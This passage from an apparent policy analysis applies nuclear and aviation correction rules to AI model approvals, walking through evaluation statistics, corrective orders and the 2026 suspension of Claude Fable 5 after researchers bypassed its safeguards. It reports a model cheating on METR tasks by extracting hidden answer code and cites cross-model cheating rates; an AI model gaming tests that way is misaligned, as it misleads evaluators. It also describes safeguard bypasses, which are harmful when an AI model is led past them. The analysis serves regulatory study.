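In 1990, according to Allison and colleagues, the NRC could change a certified design only for compliance or adequate protection. The agency has since added other grounds, but it has also made the protection last longer. A certification is now valid for 40 years under the eCFR's *Duration of certification*, up from 15. The rule that extended the duration dates from September 2025, according to FR Tracker (2025).

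A change to a certified design applies to every plant that uses it. This keeps the plants alike, but an error in the certification also stays in all of them until the NRC finishes a rulemaking or issues separate orders.

### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations, including by setting "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes once construction has begun. The agency responded in July 2026 with a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The proposal is 553 pages long and contains 17 reforms, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

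For certified designs, the proposal would remove greater standardisation from the seven grounds for a change and keep the other six, so the NRC could no longer change a design solely to make plants more alike. The proposal would also remove a condition on plant-specific orders, even though the reform is meant to restrain the agency. Special circumstances would still have to be present, but the NRC would no longer have to consider whether they outweigh any loss of safety from making one plant different from the others.

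The proposal's summary of its major provisions includes no change to the three routes in section 50.109. The version of that section in force in July 2026 dates from a 2024 amendment.

The proposal was not final in autumn 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists a comment deadline of 31 August and an expected final rule date of 26 February 2027. In October, ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reported that the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order was a different rule, on evidence from government demonstration reactors.

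Two other proposals could still affect the backfit rule. One, listed by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, covers reactor licensing, decommissioning and oversight, and the NRC planned to publish it on 14 September 2026. The other is a rulemaking on plants that are closing down, and the NRC includes the backfit rule among its subjects.

One change already in effect expands who the rule protects but leaves the routes unchanged. In January 2026 the NRC's *Commercial Non-Power Production or Utilization Facilities* (2026) extended section 50.109 to commercial nuclear facilities that don't generate power. This affects companies such as SHINE, which plans to make medical isotopes. The 2020 draft guidelines had described such facilities as outside the rule, but the NRC explained that it had only recently begun to license them and had no settled practice. The rule still doesn't cover non-commercial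 research reactors.

### Does the rule delay safety improvements?

Critics argue that the rule puts the burden of proof on the wrong party. The NRC has to show that an improvement is substantial and worth its cost, while the owner can keep running the plant as it is. This favours the existing design most when the risk is hardest to measure, because the agency has little basis for calculating the benefit of preventing a rare accident whose probability is uncertain.

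The best evidence for this view is the NRC's handling of filters on containment vents. Operators open these vents to release pressure in an accident, and a filter would remove much of the radioactive material from the escaping gas. In 2012 NRC staff recommended requiring filters at the older boiling-water reactors. The benefits the staff could quantify did not cover the cost, so they relied partly on others they could not quantify, such as an extra layer of protection if something else failed. The Commission required stronger vents in 2013, asked for more work on filtering, and ended that work in 2015 without requiring filters.

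The Commission may have been right. If severe accidents at these plants are as rare as the staff estimated, the money could probably have improved safety more elsewhere. But the backfit rule gave that estimate a lot of weight in the decision, and it came from the same kind of analysis whose omissions had worried people after Fukushima.

The backfit rule had less effect on the pace of the three 2012 orders, because none of them needed a cost-benefit finding. The NRC still took a year to issue them and required plants to comply by the end of 2016 at the latest. Designing, buying and installing the equipment took much longer than any backfit analysis could have.

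Delay also does little expected harm when a risk really is small. In the invented example, waiting a year for the new valve would lose about $104,000 in expected health benefits and $200,000 in avoided damage. These losses would be much larger if the NRC had underestimated the chance of an accident by a factor of ten, so there is good reason to finish the analysis quickly when the estimate is very uncertain.

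The industry replies that nobody will finance a plant costing billions of dollars if the regulator can keep changing the terms. A reactor earns its cost back over decades, and the owner can't move it or sell it for another use if a new demand makes it unprofitable. Stable approvals also help the public, because money spent on a change with almost no benefit is not available for a better one. This argument is persuasive in principle, but much of the evidence offered for it concerns a different problem. The NRC's 2026 proposal relies heavily on the construction of two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where the builder needed permission for many changes that hardly affected safety. The builder wanted those changes, so Vogtle is mainly evidence that an approval can be too rigid for its holder.

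A backfit rule does not guarantee stability either. In surveys from 1989 and 1990 that Allison and colleagues describe, plant owners complained that NRC staff treated optional requests as requirements. Some feared that the agency would think them uncooperative if they appealed. An owner with that fear may make the requested change without asking for the analysis that the rule requires.

The NRC's record with research reactors suggests that a regulator can be restrained without a backfit rule. By its own count, the agency has imposed requirements on non-power facilities through only four rulemakings and six orders on its own initiative since 1990, although it had kept these facilities outside section 50.109. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to impose only the minimum regulation needed on most of them. They are also much smaller and less dangerous than power plants, so the NRC probably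 had fewer reasons to demand changes.

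## Judging whether a new finding justifies action

Before the FAA or the NRC orders a correction, it has to establish facts about a machine that its staff can inspect. A regulator of AI models would usually start from a score that somebody else reported, often with a scaffold its own staff have never used. It should work through six questions in order, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary:

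1. Can the regulator or an independent laboratory reproduce the result?
2. Did the score rise because of new weights, better elicitation, a bypassed safeguard or a marking error?
3. Does the score depend on a disputable scoring rule?
4. Who else could get the same result, and at what cost?
5. Can people already do the same thing with other models?
6. Does the finding meet the legal test for an order?

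### Reproducing the result

In the invented example, the regulator approved a model under a ceiling of 30% after it succeeded in 24 of 200 runs, or 12%. Suppose a university team now reports 72 successes in 200 runs, or 36%, with a new scaffold. The usual 95% interval is

$$0.36 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{200}} \approx 29.3\% \text{ to } 42.7\%.$$

This interval includes the 30% ceiling, so the result does not clearly exceed it. If 400 runs also gave 36%, the interval would narrow to between 31.3% and 40.7%, and the result would clearly exceed the ceiling.

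The regulator should arrange 400 fresh runs instead of adding 200 to the team's, because people rarely publish scores unless they are surprising. A model whose true score was exactly 30% would reach 36% or more in about 4% of 200-run tests. If twenty teams each tried a scaffold that brought the model to exactly 30%, there would be a better than even chance that at least one got 36% or more. The regulator should also fix the number of runs in advance. A tester who keeps going until the interval is entirely above the ceiling will sometimes report a breach when the model's true score is at or below the ceiling.

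Additional runs help less if they repeat the same tasks. With 40 tasks run ten times each, and the correlation of 0.5 from the earlier calculation, the interval would be about 25% to 47%. The regulator would need new tasks to settle the question.

Requiring the whole interval to lie above the ceiling gives the holder the benefit of the doubt. The regulator did the opposite at approval, when it took the top of the interval and added an allowance. A new model that scored 36% in 200 runs would not have been approved. Customers have come to rely on the model, which is some reason to demand stronger evidence now, but the regulator shouldn't simply ignore the university's result. At AISI's average of $10 for a long hacking attempt, 400 more runs would cost about $4,000, probably less than a week of arguing over the existing result.

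Whoever repeats the test needs more access than an ordinary customer has. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. Under the confidentiality agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions. A regulator would need the same access and the freedom to publish its conclusions without the certificate holder's approval.

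### Finding out what changed

The regulator should first repeat the original test on the approved weights. If the model again scores about 12%, the regulator can add the new scaffold and attribute the rise to elicitation. If the original test now gives 30%, something other than the scaffold has changed.

A higher score in later testing may come from a change in the model's weights. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in 3 of 10 runs. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. The later runs used a newer checkpoint, so the two results are for different weights.

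The scores for The Last Ones were not enough to establish that the later checkpoint was more capable. If the two checkpoints had been equally capable, at least six of the nine successes would still have fallen in the later runs by chance about 18% of the time. AISI could attribute the improvement to the change of checkpoint because it knew which one it was testing. A regulator that had recorded only the name "Mythos Preview" might have spent weeks looking for an improved scaffold, or corrected an approval that was never wrong.

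Safeguards can change a score even more. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of multistage hacking challenges, with 50 attempts under each of three safeguard settings. The public setting blocked every attempt at the first prompt. Under the setting for approved defenders, the model succeeded four times and hit a block in the other 46. Under the setting for approved penetration testers, it hit no blocks and succeeded 34 times.

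The model did not change, so the rise in its measured success rate from zero to 68% did not reflect a gain in capability. This is why the regulator has to measure a ceiling with safeguards off.

### Checking the scoring

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

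| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

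Under a ceiling of 24 hours, the first estimate would put the model below the limit and the other two would put it above. The regulator should choose the rule based on the danger it is worried about. A model that steals the answer to a 40-hour programming task has not shown that it can do 40 hours of programming, so counting the theft as a success would be wrong for a ceiling on software work. But stealing the answer may take hacking skill, so the regulator should record the theft as a separate finding and test that skill directly.

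The choice of rule would also affect some developers much more than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Treating cheating as failure would barely change Astra's score on such tasks, but it could hide much of what Gemini can do honestly. A run that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have finished without it.

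A revision can also lower a model's measured capability. METR estimates time horizons by fitting a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. In March 2026 it corrected an error that had made these curves too shallow, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). A model listed at 12.5 hours could therefore have dropped to 10 hours without anyone running it again. If a regulator had restricted that model for exceeding an 11-hour ceiling, the holder would have deserved to have the restriction lifted. The regulator would also have had to recalculate the score of every other model it had approved using the same method.

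Even after the correction, defensible choices give quite different answers. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all of METR's tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the public ones. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR suspects the gap mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result. METR also found that counting every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success would *reduce* the model's time horizon from about 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks.

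Stating a ceiling as a pass rate on fixed tasks avoids the problems of curve fitting, but not the problems of having too few hard tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. AISI had six hacking tasks of that length, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even on a small token budget. A test like that can show that a model is above a ceiling, but not by how much.

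### Who could repeat the result

Even if the 36% result survives these checks, its importance depends on who else could get it. McFadyen and colleagues argue that scores at large token budgets indicate what well-funded users could achieve, while scores at small budgets are more informative about misuse by people with few resources. A regulator therefore needs to know the cost of each result as well as its score.

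If one attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker who keeps trying until one succeeds will spend $c/p$ on average. At $10 an attempt, the new scaffold cuts the cost of a success from $83 to $28. If the scaffold raised the price of an attempt to $200, a success would cost $556, which is more than the original $83 but still too little to deter a serious attacker. Cost becomes an obstacle when the method needs millions of dollars of fine-tuning. The skill required can also be an obstacle, but not if the scaffold is a free download that works once installed.

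Anthropic has proposed a severity score for bypassed safeguards that covers similar points. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) named four criteria, and the company then published a fuller draft:

| Criterion | What it measures | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools do the same | Expert-level results, or much faster work by experts |
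| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many unrelated tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | The effort and skill with AI models needed to turn it into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The method is public |

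The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is 0. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the calculated level, for example if the developer has no quick way to stop the bypass, but can't lower it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since drafted a similar framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum scores each criterion from 0 to 3 and advises against relying on the draft during the comment period, which ends on 21 December 2026.

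Anthropic's score is a reasonable way to decide which bypass to deal with first, but it is less suitable for deciding whether an approval was wrong. Because its component scores are added together, a modest bypass that is public and easy to use could outrank a much more serious one known only to a trusted researcher. Publishing the more serious one would raise its score without changing the model's capability. The score also measures capability gain against other tools, not against a ceiling, so a model could go from 12% to 90% on a dangerous test and still get zero if another tool had already reached 90%.

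### Whether only capability beyond rival models should count

Anthropic used this kind of comparison to argue that the bypass behind the June 2026 order was minor. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack, and all eight other models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic was defending its own product, but other laboratories could repeat the comparison.

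If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, restricting one model may not stop any attacks, and it takes a tool away from defenders. It also penalises the developer whose model happened to be tested most. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that overall security depends heavily on the weakest models attackers can reach, which suggests that a regulator could easily focus on the wrong model.

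If a regulator judged new findings against rival models' scores, each approval would loosen the standard for the next. Suppose the regulator ignores any score no more than 5 points above the best rival's. Starting from 30%, six successive models could reach 60% without any of them counting as a breach. If two models both exceeded their ceilings, the regulator could also use each one's score to excuse the other's.

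Competition could make a ceiling useless even without further approvals. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. On that forecast, a ceiling meant to keep such hacking ability off the market would have lapsed within a year under the rival standard.

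Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that found it just before then would have helped attackers greatly. A model that finds it today has a capability gain of zero, because every scanner detects it. This is sensible for Log4Shell, since defenders know about the flaw and can patch it. But when five more companies release models that can plan a network attack, defenders are no safer and attackers have five more places to get help. It is therefore a mistake for a standard to treat both changes as a higher baseline, because the second makes the danger more widespread, not smaller.

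A regulator should keep the ceiling fixed when deciding whether a model has breached it, and compare the model with its rivals to decide how urgent the breach is and how many models the response should cover. It should count only rival capabilities that it cannot withdraw, such as those of models whose weights anyone can download. A developer who publishes powerful weights would then weaken the case for urgent action against other developers, which is uncomfortable but reflects the regulator's real loss of control over those capabilities.

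### Applying the aviation test

Under the aviation test, the regulator needs to find an unsafe condition that probably exists in other products of the same design. Showing that other copies share the condition is trivial for an AI model, because every copy has the same weights. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding whether 36% is unsafe.

If a model exceeds its certified ceiling, the approval was mistaken, but that doesn't prove the model is dangerous outside the test. AISI's simulated networks, for example, have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. From its tests on them, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

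The regulator can deal with this in advance by stating in the approval why it set the ceiling where it did. If it chose 30% because it judged that serious misuse becomes likely above that level, it can treat 36% as an unsafe condition unless the holder produces evidence to the contrary. If it chose 30% as a round number well below any known danger, it needs more evidence that 36% is unsafe before it acts.

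### Applying the nuclear tests

The compliance exception may be available if the approval set a capability ceiling for the model, but not if it set one for a specific configuration and users of the product can't add the new scaffold.

The holder could cite the Exelon decision, which kept the NRC from using this exception to impose a new judgement about facts its earlier reviewers had known. The regulator's testers also knew the methods of their time and made a reasonable estimate. But the NRC staff had only reassessed old evidence, whereas this regulator has 144 successes in 400 new runs, so its revision looks more like correcting a factual mistake. The holder would have a much better case if the regulator had run no new tests and had just decided that its allowance of 1.6 should have been 2.

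To use the adequate-protection exception, the regulator would have to find that keeping the model at or below 30% is necessary for the basic level of safety, or redefine that level. This route suits a ceiling on help with mass-casualty weapons. It would be hard to justify for every small breach of every ceiling, and using it that way would make the cost-benefit route pointless.

The cost-benefit route needs an estimate of how much harm a correction would prevent. Suppose the correction costs $30 million a year and the harm would cost $50 billion. Cutting the annual probability of that harm by 0.1 percentage points is worth

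$$0.001 \times \$50\text{ billion} = \$50\text{ million},$$

so the correction is worth its cost. A cut of 0.01 points is worth $5 million, and the correction fails. The answer changes at 0.06 points.

Better testing of the model would hardly help to choose between these figures. Suppose four groups a year would attempt the attack, the correction would return their success rate on the test from 36% to 12%, and one success in a thousand would lead to the disaster. The correction would then cut the annual probability by

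$$4 \times 0.24 \times 0.001 \approx 0.1\text{ percentage points}.$$

If only one success in ten thousand led to the disaster, the cut would be about 0.01 points. Changing this guess about how often success leads to disaster changes the estimated benefit by a factor of ten, while the uncertainty left after 400 runs changes it by a factor of about 1.5 across the interval. Nobody can measure how often success leads to disaster in a laboratory, and there have been too few disasters to estimate it from history.

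Rival models affect this calculation even if the law doesn't mention them. Suppose two models exceed their ceilings. Correcting only one costs $30 million and prevents nothing, because attackers would switch to the other. Correcting both costs $60 million, but is worth $100 million if it cuts the annual probability by 0.2 percentage points. A regulator that analysed each model separately would reject both corrections, so it should analyse them together.

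### How models differ from aircraft and reactors

The risk from a defective aircraft builds up with flying time, so the FAA could think it tolerable to wait a few months for new 737 MAX software. A new scaffold works on every copy of a model as soon as the scaffold is published, so the regulator has less time to decide. However, a holder that runs the model on its own servers can also correct every copy at once.

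Aviation and nuclear forecasts treat most failures as accidents, but misuse of a model is deliberate. A score of 36% might mean that the model almost always succeeds on a third of the tasks and almost never on the rest. An attacker who can choose tasks will pick from that third, so the average understates the danger. An attacker can also look for a way around the correction.

Publishing a finding is riskier here than in aviation. Pilots need to know what is wrong with their aircraft, but a full description of a dangerous scaffold would also let readers use it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a compromise in Anthropic's reporting programme for Fable 5. Researchers may publish a bypass once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report it to other affected developers. A regulator could similarly announce the score and the affected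 weights immediately, and withhold the scaffold until the holder has acted. Independent laboratories would still need confidential access to the scaffold to check the finding. Withholding the scaffold protects little if it is already public.

More capability is not in itself a defect. The ability to find software vulnerabilities, for example, is useful to defenders as well as attackers. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a capability that counts as advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says partners in its defensive programme used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026.

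A cost-benefit analysis has to count the defensive work a correction would prevent as a cost. If the correction in the example also cost defenders $30 million a year in lost protection, its total cost would rise to $60 million, more than even the larger estimate of its benefit. The loss would be much smaller for a capability with few legitimate uses, such as making a pathogen more contagious, so the same score above the ceiling could justify an order for that capability but not for one in cybersecurity.

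## Choosing a corrective order and lifting it

Suspending an AI model is the quickest way to stop people misusing it, but it also stops legitimate users' work, and a less restrictive order will often address the same danger. The regulator should fit the order to what it has found, and it can impose a temporary restriction while testing continues.

### Orders from mild to severe

The times in this table assume that the holder runs the model on its own servers.

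| Order | Finding it answers | Time to take effect | How the regulator checks compliance | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to deployers | A credible report that nobody has confirmed | Hours | Collects replies from deployers | Deployers ignore it or don't know they use the model |
| Closer monitoring | A weakness with no sign of serious misuse | Days | Sends test requests and sees whether the holder notices | The holder sees misuse only after it happens |
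| Cap on token budget or tools | A score above the ceiling that needs a large budget or a particular tool | Hours to days | Tries to exceed the cap from ordinary accounts | Users split one job between sessions or accounts |
| New safeguard | A bypass, or excess capability in a narrow field | Days to weeks | Has independent testers attack it | Attackers find another bypass, or it blocks too much harmless work |
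| Limited access | A capability too dangerous for the public but useful to known users | Days | Compares the approved list with account records | The list grows, or an approved user shares access |
| Higher approval class | A confirmed breach that stricter duties can control | Months | Audits the holder | The danger continues until the duties apply |
| Suspension | A serious danger that milder orders can't control in time | Hours | Tries to reach the model by every route | Users switch to equally dangerous models, or the order outlasts its reason |
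| Withdrawal | A danger that no available measure can control | Hours | Checks that the holder has shut the model down and secured the weights | Copies survive elsewhere |

A notice can fail if a business does not know that it uses the model. The business might have bought a sales tool that sends requests to the model, or set its software to adopt the newest version automatically. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for such indirect connections, including alternative model names and fallback settings. A deployer should therefore confirm in its reply that it has searched its systems, not just that it received the notice.

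Monitoring depends on records, and Anthropic kept customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate bypasses. The US government acted only three days after the model's public release, so an order could have required Anthropic to search all use since then for the reported technique.

The regulator can estimate how tight a cap has to be. In the invented example, the model scored 36% with a new scaffold, against a ceiling of 30%. Suppose it used 10 million tokens per attempt, and each tenfold cut in the budget lowers the score by 10 points. A cap of $B$ million tokens then gives a score of about

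$$36 - 10\log_{10}\frac{10}{B}.$$

A cap of 2.5 million would lower the score to the ceiling, and a cap of 800,000 would lower it to 25%. But a user could ask the model to summarise its work before reaching the cap, then paste the summary into a new session. The cap would then mostly inconvenience honest users with long jobs.

A safeguard with a high block rate can also be less protective than it sounds. If a classifier blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the holder closes the account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 5% per account. The regulator should therefore order the holder to respond to repeated attempts as well as improve the classifier.

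When the regulator moves a model to a higher approval class, it accepts the newly found capability and adds duties, such as stronger protection of the weights, identity checks on customers and regular audits. Because the holder may need months to comply, the regulator would usually combine this order with one that takes effect sooner. If the regulator withdraws the approval, it should still require the holder to keep a secure copy of the weights for later tests.

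### Hosted models and released weights

A holder that runs a model only on its own servers can change it for all users at once. If other companies also host the model, the order has to cover them. Fable 5, for example, was available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Even when a model is hosted, an order can't retrieve attack code that users have already saved. Users may also have copied some of the model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this.

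Released weights are much harder to control because anyone who has downloaded them has a complete copy that runs without contacting the developer. The developer can't update that copy or switch it off. Its owner can remove the classifier, ignore a token cap and fine-tune away the model's refusals, as OpenAI's team did with gpt-oss. If the developer deletes the official download, fewer people will get new copies, but existing owners can keep using and sharing theirs.

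The regulator can still order cloud companies to stop running the model and download sites to remove it. These orders work best for very large models, because most people would have to rent the hardware to run them. They do little about a model that runs on a laptop, or about hosts in countries that don't cooperate.

The regulator can also act on later versions. If a better scaffold has shown that the released model exceeds its ceiling, the regulator can test the developer's next model with that scaffold and block the release of its weights. It could also require the developer to offer each new model only as a hosted service for six months before publishing the weights, which would give testers time to find better elicitation methods while a correction is still possible.

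The remaining option is to protect the targets. If the model can find software flaws, the regulator could warn the people who maintain important software and pay for them to search their own code with the same model. If the model can help make pathogens, the regulator could tighten the checks that companies make before selling synthetic DNA. These defences also help against other models, but they can take years and won't cover every target.

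### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and private testers had helped it attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the release. Anthropic said none had found a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved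 the release. Another source close to the company told Axios only that the government had not objected.

Relations between Anthropic and the White House were already poor. In *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post story in The Spokesman-Review, two unnamed White House officials said the government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos early, and later learned that about 50 more had received it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The officials said Anthropic took days to identify the new recipients. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld a partner's name and said it had quickly revoked the Korean company's access.

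On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

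The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got on 12 June. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) reports that senior officials also described the export controls as a last resort. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details.

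At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and set no end date, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, presumably including some who could have helped repair the safeguards.

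### What the two sides said about the danger

Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It also cited its own tests, which showed that weaker models could do the same. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that a company source told Reuters developers had already fixed the flaws.

Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was out of proportion to the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

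The government's public account is much less detailed. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. According to the Harvard Law Review, he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would enable. An administration official told Axios that rival models posed no comparable threat because they did not surpass Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the order by moving to fix the bypass or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

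Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, gave the fullest statement on the record. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee in July, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. The government does not appear to have published that evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whether it found anything worse than Anthropic described.

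Anthropic's tests on weaker models don't fully answer the government's concern. They show that Amazon's researchers gained little, but a more persistent attacker might have gained more from the same bypass. Anthropic had said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model, and Fable 5 had the same weights. Anthropic replied that many bypasses unlock only one narrow behaviour, and that this one unlocked only routine defensive work that the classifier had blocked as a precaution.

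A few days of independent testing could have done a lot to settle this disagreement. In the meantime, the government could have ordered Anthropic to block a wider range of cybersecurity requests while leaving Fable 5 available for other work. This would have blocked more harmless requests and might have missed some dangerous ones, but it would have been much less disruptive than a worldwide shutdown.

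### How the government lifted the order

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. An official told the Washington Post that the administration wanted stronger protections on Fable 5 and a full account of who had received Mythos. The government was therefore using one order to settle two complaints, and the one about Mythos recipients was unrelated to Amazon's bypass.

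On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list at any time. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

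So the version with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes sense because the government knew who would use it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The earlier dispute over 50 extra recipients shows why an approved list needs regular checks.

Anthropic says it worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model might provide some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

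Anthropic also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", though CAISI does not appear to have published its own account. If Anthropic's account is accurate, CAISI considered the old safeguards extraordinarily strong even though they let Amazon's technique through, so its assessment is weak evidence that no other gaps remain.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he based the decision on the bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks the models now presented. Thomas and colleagues report that his letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if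 Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic restored public access on 1 July, nearly 19 days after the shutdown.

### How far the case applies to a certified ceiling

Fable 5 had no certificate or official ceiling, so the government was not correcting an approval in the sense used here. It used export law, which governs who may receive a technology, and therefore restricted users by nationality even though the bypass worked the same way for everyone.

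The dispute also concerned a safeguard. Anthropic and the government already knew that the model was very good at hacking, which is why Fable 5 had strong safeguards and Mythos 5 had few users. Amazon's researchers did not show that the weights could do more than anyone had thought, so their finding would not have changed a certified ceiling measured with safeguards off.

The case is still useful evidence about how to write an order, especially when compared with EASA's November 2025 emergency directive on the Airbus A320.

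| | A320 emergency directive | Fable 5 order |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | EASA published the incident, the suspected computer and the worst likely result | Lutnick cited a risk of diversion in a private letter, which journalists later obtained |
| Scope | Aircraft with one computer version in listed configurations | All foreign nationals, which in practice meant every user |
| Corrective action | Replace or modify the computer | Apply for a licence, with no technical correction specified |
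| Terms of return | Fly again once the aircraft has an acceptable computer | "Until further notice" |
| Exceptions | Up to three flights without passengers to move an aircraft | None for repair work until the letter of 26 June |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Commerce Department, because EASA already had a replacement to offer. The FAA's 2018 directive on the 737 MAX was badly written too, and the FAA also normally gives private notice first when it issues emergency directives.

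Secrecy about the technique was reasonable, but the Commerce Department could have described the problem in general terms, as Anthropic did the same evening. It could also have told Anthropic privately what the company had to correct.

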